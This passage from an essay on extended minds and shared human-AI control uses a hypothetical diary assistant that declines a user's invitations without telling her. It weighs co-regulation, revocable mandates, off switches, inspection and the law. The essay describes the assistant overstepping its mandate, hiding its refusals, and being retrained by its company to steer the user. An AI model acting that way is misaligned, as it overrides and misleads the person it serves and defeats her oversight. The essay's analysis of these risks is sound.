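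Advocates could answer that people would be the host cell and the AI the newcomer, but being there first doesn't guarantee people the host's role if the AI does most of the planning. Evolution also involved an enormous number of attempts at such partnerships, and most of the failures have left no trace. A person deciding whether to merge would have one attempt and might not be able to undo it.

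## Proposals for dividing control over a shared mind

Someone who merged with an AI might not be able to undo it, but people can still change how they share control with ordinary assistants. Suppose Leah has an assistant that answers her invitations and fills in her diary. A year ago she told it to protect her time because she was writing a book. It has since declined a choir reunion and a colleague's farewell dinner, though she would have accepted both. She learned about the dinner when the colleague asked why she hadn't come.

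The assistant may have misread Leah. It may share her goal and believe that the book needs every free evening, or it may serve a goal of the company that made it. She can't tell which from a refused invitation, so a good arrangement would have to help in all three cases.

### Two parts that constrain each other

Gutoreva and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the whole human–AI system. They propose cognitive co-regulation, in which the person and the AI regulate each other. The person sets goals, makes value judgements and interprets the context, while the AI finds patterns, estimates probabilities and works out the consequences of different choices. Most of their design principles concern what the AI should reveal. It should justify its advice, state its uncertainty, draw on varied sources and show where its information comes from. It should also show people what it is attending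 to and prompt them to check its work when the stakes are high.

Leah's assistant might then tell her on Monday that it plans to decline the reunion because she turned down the last four evening events, and that it is only 60% sure she would agree. Leah could reply that she had the flu that month. The assistant could object that she is two chapters behind. They would probably catch a misreading this way, and they would also discuss any real disagreement about how to finish the book.

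Gutoreva and colleagues define co-regulation as a process in which neither party fully controls the outcome, but they give no rule for ending a deadlock. Without one, control passes to the party that prefers what happens by default. Suppose a person wants to accept an invitation, their AI assistant wants to decline it, and they still disagree when the reply is due. The invitation lapses as if it had been refused, so the assistant gets its way. If they were arguing about whether to cancel a subscription that renews automatically, whoever wanted to keep it would get their way.

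Their division of labour suggests that the person should decide questions of goals and values. But the assistant could treat the reunion as a question of means, because Leah has already set the goal of finishing the book. Someone has to decide whether the question is about goals or means. If Leah decides, she is in charge and the assistant is her adviser, which may be sensible but is hardly mutual.

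Gutoreva and colleagues answer several objections, including that co-regulation needs two parties with goals, whereas an AI system only produces statistically likely output. They reply that they are describing effects on how people think and behave, which don't depend on whether the AI has goals. That seems right for Leah, who misses the reunion whether or not the assistant wanted her to.

Another objection is that engineers already know how to keep people in charge of automation, by choosing suitable levels of it and helping people trust it to the right degree. Gutoreva and colleagues answer that this assumes a supervisor who can recover control, and that an AI agent working through many steps can change how people think before they see anything to correct. But co-regulation has the same problem. If the assistant has changed how Leah judges invitations, she is less able to constrain it.

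Critics could also say that real coordination requires shared goals and partners who adapt at similar speeds. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that experts and novices manage to coordinate. But an expert and a novice usually want the same result, so the example shows only that people can coordinate despite a difference in skill.

They admit that nobody has directly validated the framework and that how to measure its main concepts is still an open problem. They developed it mainly for conversational AI and warn that it may not hold for agents that act over long periods, as a diary assistant does.

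One proposed measure is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. Suppose Leah accepts half of her invitations, in no predictable pattern. The mutual information is 1 bit per invitation whether she always follows the assistant's advice or the assistant always copies her decision. The measure therefore shows how closely the two are coupled, but not who is in control. Another proposed measure is how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, which would be more useful if researchers also knew what each person would have concluded alone.

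### A standing mandate

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, considers an always-present assistant that has to decide when to act without being told to, and when to ask, wait or stay silent. Ferreira proposes giving it a mandate, a record of what it may do on someone's behalf. The person creates the mandate and can revoke it. It sets out the goals, scope, duration, acceptable risk and any other limits.

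An agent with no mandate is autonomous in Ferreira's terms, even if a company owns it, and an agent with one is delegated. "Symbiotic agency" is delegated agency that meets some further conditions:

- The mandate stands, so it carries over from one task to the next.
- The agent stays coupled to the person's situation and estimates their condition, such as how tired they are, while keeping track of how uncertain the estimate is.
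- The agent learns what matters to this particular person, within limits the person has authorised.

Ferreira also separates roles that people often confuse. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for and answers to. When the principal is an individual, Ferreira also calls them the user. The delegator assigns a particular task, and the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. If Leah lets her publicist schedule interviews through the assistant, the publicist is the delegator for those interviews, but Leah is still the principal. The company that runs the assistant is its owner. Leah can end the assistant's authority to act for her by revoking the mandate, but the power to shut it down may belong to the company alone.

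To act on a mandate, the agent has to translate it into intentions, a policy on what it may do, and a profile of what matters. "Protect my time" might become an intention to keep evenings free, permission to decline events, and a profile that ranks writing above company. Leah did not mention choirs, so the agent has to infer how her instruction applies to them. Ferreira identifies this translation as one of the first places where delegation can fail.

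Several rules then limit the agent's authority. If it passes a task to another agent, it can pass on no more authority than it has. If several parties set hard limits, the agent may do only what all of them permit. Leah's instructions widen the mandate only if she issues them as amendments. Ferreira writes that the agent may learn to act better within its bounds but "may not learn its way out of them".

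Leah's mandate could let the assistant decline invitations from strangers and require it to ask about those from friends and colleagues. Declining the reunion would then be a violation, whatever the assistant believed about the book. If the mandate had left the matter open, Ferreira would measure the failure as agency loss:

L = V(best permitted action) − V(chosen action)

Here V is the value of an action judged by the mandate, using the best available evidence. Suppose asking Leah is worth 8, accepting provisionally is worth 6 and declining is worth 3. The assistant declined, so the loss is 5. Ferreira excludes violations from this calculation so that a forbidden action that turns out well can't improve the agent's record.

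Another rule would have helped Leah even without a detailed mandate. When two actions would do the job adequately, the agent should prefer the one with the smaller footprint, the one that changes less, uses fewer resources and is easier to reverse. Asking Leah interrupts her for ten seconds, whereas missing a dinner can't be undone. The off-switch game gave a related reason to ask, which is that the machine is uncertain about what the person wants.

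Ferreira gives an example of an agent following such limits. It overhears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday and the user agree. It records the obligation, sees that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. Its policy forbids sending anything unconfirmed, so it leaves that to the user and waits for a pause in the conversation before mentioning any of this. Ferreira acknowledges that the colleague never agreed to let the agent listen, and that this remains an open problem because a user can't consent on behalf of other people.

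The paper offers definitions, a method for classifying agents and proposals for future tests, but no experiments or finished system, so it is unknown whether people would write good mandates or keep them up to date. The overall score it proposes for agents also depends on choices that Ferreira leaves to evaluators. The score is an agent's capability multiplied by exp(−β × total severity of violations), where β sets how strict the evaluator is. An assistant with a capability of 0.9 and ten violations of severity 0.1 scores 0.33 if β is 1, and 0.81 if β is 0.1.

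A mandate settles deadlocks because the person who can revoke it makes the final decision. It also records what Leah wanted before the assistant had a year to influence her, though it could hold her to a plan that no longer suits her. Giving each mandate an expiry date would force her to reconsider it, much as Zhao and Lin want researchers to keep renewing the consent of people with brain implants.

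### Conditions for remaining part of a mind

A person can revoke a mandate at a good moment only if they keep judging how the assistant is doing. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, makes this continuing judgement a condition of mind extension by adding "maintainability" to Clark's conditions of use, access and trust. Maintainability requires the person to keep checking that the tool meets Clark's conditions, since it could later fail them, and to remove it if it does.

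One of Oliveira's reviewers asked what would happen if the AI did the checking. Oliveira replies that designers must make the AI subordinate to the person and install an off switch before coupling the two. Oliveira also advises people to delay forming such systems until they understand AI better. People like Leah have already formed them, but the advice could still apply to implants.

The argument rests on the strong claim that a dispute over control is inevitable once two intelligent agents form one cognitive system. Oliveira draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued in 1960 that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. Oliveira also cites a 2018 experiment by David Ha, in which an AI system could redesign the body of a simulated walking robot. It made the robot so tall that it could reach its target by falling over. The goal was badly specified, but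 the AI wasn't competing with Ha for control. Leah's assistant may likewise be doing exactly what she told it to. These examples are better evidence that frequent checking is needed than that a struggle over control is inevitable.

Leah's assistant could also pass the check. It is always available, it never double-books her, and she can look up any appointment in seconds. To find the fault, she would have to see the invitations it declined. Robert Clowes's condition that people must be able to scrutinise and revise what an extension of their mind holds would help here. Clowes and colleagues add that people might do well to incorporate only tools they can understand, at least in principle, which includes understanding when the tools are likely to fail. They offer this as advice on living well with technology, not as a rule for manufacturers.

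Inspection would let Leah see what the assistant had refused and, ideally, why. Revision would let her restore the choir and be sure that the change lasted. She needs both, since with inspection alone she could only find out what she was missing. An assistant built on a neural network may have no readable rule to inspect, but she could still test it by sending invented invitations that differ only in the sender. If it accepted a dinner with her publisher and refused the same dinner with her sister, she would learn something about its priorities.

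### Whether the tool should stay noticeable

Many philosophers hold that a tool can extend a mind only if its user hardly notices it, as an expert carpenter attends to the nail and hardly thinks about the hammer. But people tend not to inspect a tool they have stopped noticing. Some image-recognition systems make bizarre mistakes after tiny changes to a picture, and Michael Wheeler warned that someone who used such a system without noticing it might adopt its mistakes as their own beliefs. He proposed designing these systems so that users remain aware of them, though he later seemed to favour a balance between seamless and intrusive design.

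*Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (Naeem and Hauser, 2024) argues that people can use AI seamlessly and still be responsible. It imagines EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind person. An early version doesn't mention doors, and one user, Amna, keeps walking into them. She has to keep her attention on the device, so she can't use it seamlessly. Later she learns to ignore its silences and rely on what it does say, without having to think about it. Another user, Saira, knows there is a table in her kitchen, so when EarSpeak fails to mention it, the contradiction draws her attention to the device.

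Naeem and Hauser's main requirement is that the person would notice if their way of using the tool became unreliable. People can develop this sensitivity through long use, or faster if they know the subject or understand how the device works. Designers can help by making a tool display its confidence and fail in obvious ways. A version of EarSpeak that shuts down at the first sign of trouble may be safer than one that keeps guessing. Naeem and Hauser concede that AI systems prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable during use.

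Leah's case seems to fall under that concession. A refused invitation is like EarSpeak's silence about a table, but an EarSpeak user can compare that silence with the kitchen itself, while Leah has nothing similar to check. She didn't know about the reunion, so an empty evening in her diary doesn't conflict with anything she believes. The assistant could record accepted meetings without notifying her and still tell her about every refusal. Experiments in which biased writing assistants changed people's views without their noticing also support some of Wheeler's caution.

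Their account also concerns whether people form true beliefs. Leah's diary could be accurate in every entry and still be full of the wrong events, so she can't tell from its reliability alone whose goals it serves.

### The company that owns the assistant

Suppose the company behind the assistant also sells writing software, and an update trains the assistant to increase the hours people spend using that software. The assistant starts declining more of Leah's dinner invitations, and each refusal still fits her instruction to protect her time. Leah stays in, writes more, and gradually comes to think of herself as someone who doesn't go out much. The company now has goal control over the assistant and, to some extent, over Leah.

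None of the proposals handles this easily. Under co-regulation, Leah and the assistant would negotiate while the company changed the assistant's goals. Ferreira's distinction between owner and principal at least makes the conflict visible, since owning an agent gives the company no right to rewrite Leah's mandate. But the company runs the software that stores the mandate, interprets it and produces the log that Leah reads. Oliveira's off switch would let her leave, but only if she noticed a reason to.

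Leah may not be able to tell from her own records whether she is missing dinners because of an update or a busy month, but records from many users could show the difference. If thousands of people with different lives began missing dinners in the same week, the update would be the likely cause. An outside auditor could look for such patterns, but only with access to the company's data.

Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, quoted by Clowes and colleagues, compare modifying an AI extender to modifying the brain, and want manufacturers to obtain informed consent before they update or discontinue one. Clowes and colleagues show why a strict version of this rule would be awkward. Correcting an app that gives its user false facts about basketball changes what the user believes, but few users would object. Some updates protect people from hackers. An app may also stop working if its user refuses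 an update, which leaves the user little real choice about consenting.

A narrower rule could require consent only for updates that change the assistant's goals. Leah would then have a say in the new training but not in a security patch. But retraining can unintentionally shift a system's priorities, so the company would have to test for such shifts before it knew whether to ask for her consent.

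### Public or personal ownership

Ownership may matter more than consent to particular updates. In *Relational equality for extended minds*, Carter (2025) asks what people owe one another as equals if minds extend into their surroundings. Carter argues that everyone has an interest in surroundings that support the thinking they value. If a tool is literally part of someone's mind, that person also has an interest in its contents being ones they wouldn't reject on reflection, a standard Carter takes from Christman. Sceptics can accept the first interest because it doesn't depend on the strong form of the extended mind thesis.

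Carter argues that people used to own their software, which came as a complete product and kept its data on the owner's device or a disk. Companies now typically rent out important programs and store people's files on company servers, so customers can lose access if they can't keep paying or the company goes out of business. In April 2025, for example, LG announced that it would close the update service for its phones. Carter argues that compensating people who lose such tools may not be enough, because the loss affects who they are. Carter also suggests that equality may require public ownership of the servers, so that democratic control offsets the companies' power.

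Public ownership would remove the profit motive for keeping Leah at her desk, but it would give a government access to a record of everyone she meets. Citizens can vote out a government but not a company, though one voter has little influence over how a national diary service treats her. Carter presents public ownership only as a possibility and doesn't work out how it would run.

Personal ownership would put the tool under the control of the person who thinks with it. Orestis Palermos has proposed that only that person should have access to the contents of their extended mind. Clowes and colleagues object that some resources work better when people share them. Wikipedia, for instance, is reliable partly because many readers can correct it. They also point out that a storage company would have to monitor its customers to learn which files counted as parts of their minds. They mention personal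 data stores as another way to protect someone's data, along with trusts, in which an independent party looks after it.

The Wikipedia objection barely applies to a diary, since nobody else needs to correct it. If the assistant ran on Leah's own computer, the company also couldn't change it overnight. But she would have to maintain and secure it herself, and it would still have the goals it was trained to have. If the company had already trained it to keep her writing, owning a copy wouldn't help.

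### What the law protects in 2026

The law has moved fastest on brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the amendment, then sued Emotiv, a US company whose headset had recorded his brain activity and stored the data on its servers. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It also held that using such data for research required his express consent, even if the company had anonymized it. This consent requirement matters for control as well as privacy, because a company can use anonymous data to train a system that predicts and influences the people whose brains were recorded.

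In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, a non-binding document that governments may draw on when they write laws. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against non-medical uses of neurotechnology on children.

Leah's diary contains no brain data, so the Chilean amendment and the American privacy laws would do little to protect her, even though the diary may reveal more about her intentions than a headset could. Anyone who accepts the extended mind thesis has reason to find this distinction between brain data and a diary arbitrary.

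The European Union's AI Act covers influence that doesn't involve the brain directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban might protect Otto from his ticket-selling notebook if the harm were serious enough.

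Leah would struggle to show that the ban applies. One missed dinner is not a significant harm, although a year of them might be. Another difficulty is that the ban concerns decisions people make under an assistant's influence. The ban therefore fits an assistant that talks Leah into staying at home better than one that decides for her and never mentions the invitation.

Other EU laws give Leah more modest help. Data-protection law entitles her to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, which might include the refused invitations. Under consumer law, a company must clearly tell customers when it changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, they can end the contract free of charge, usually within 30 days. But Leah would have to notice within that time that the assistant had become worse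 for her, when all she could see was a quieter diary and a book that was going well.
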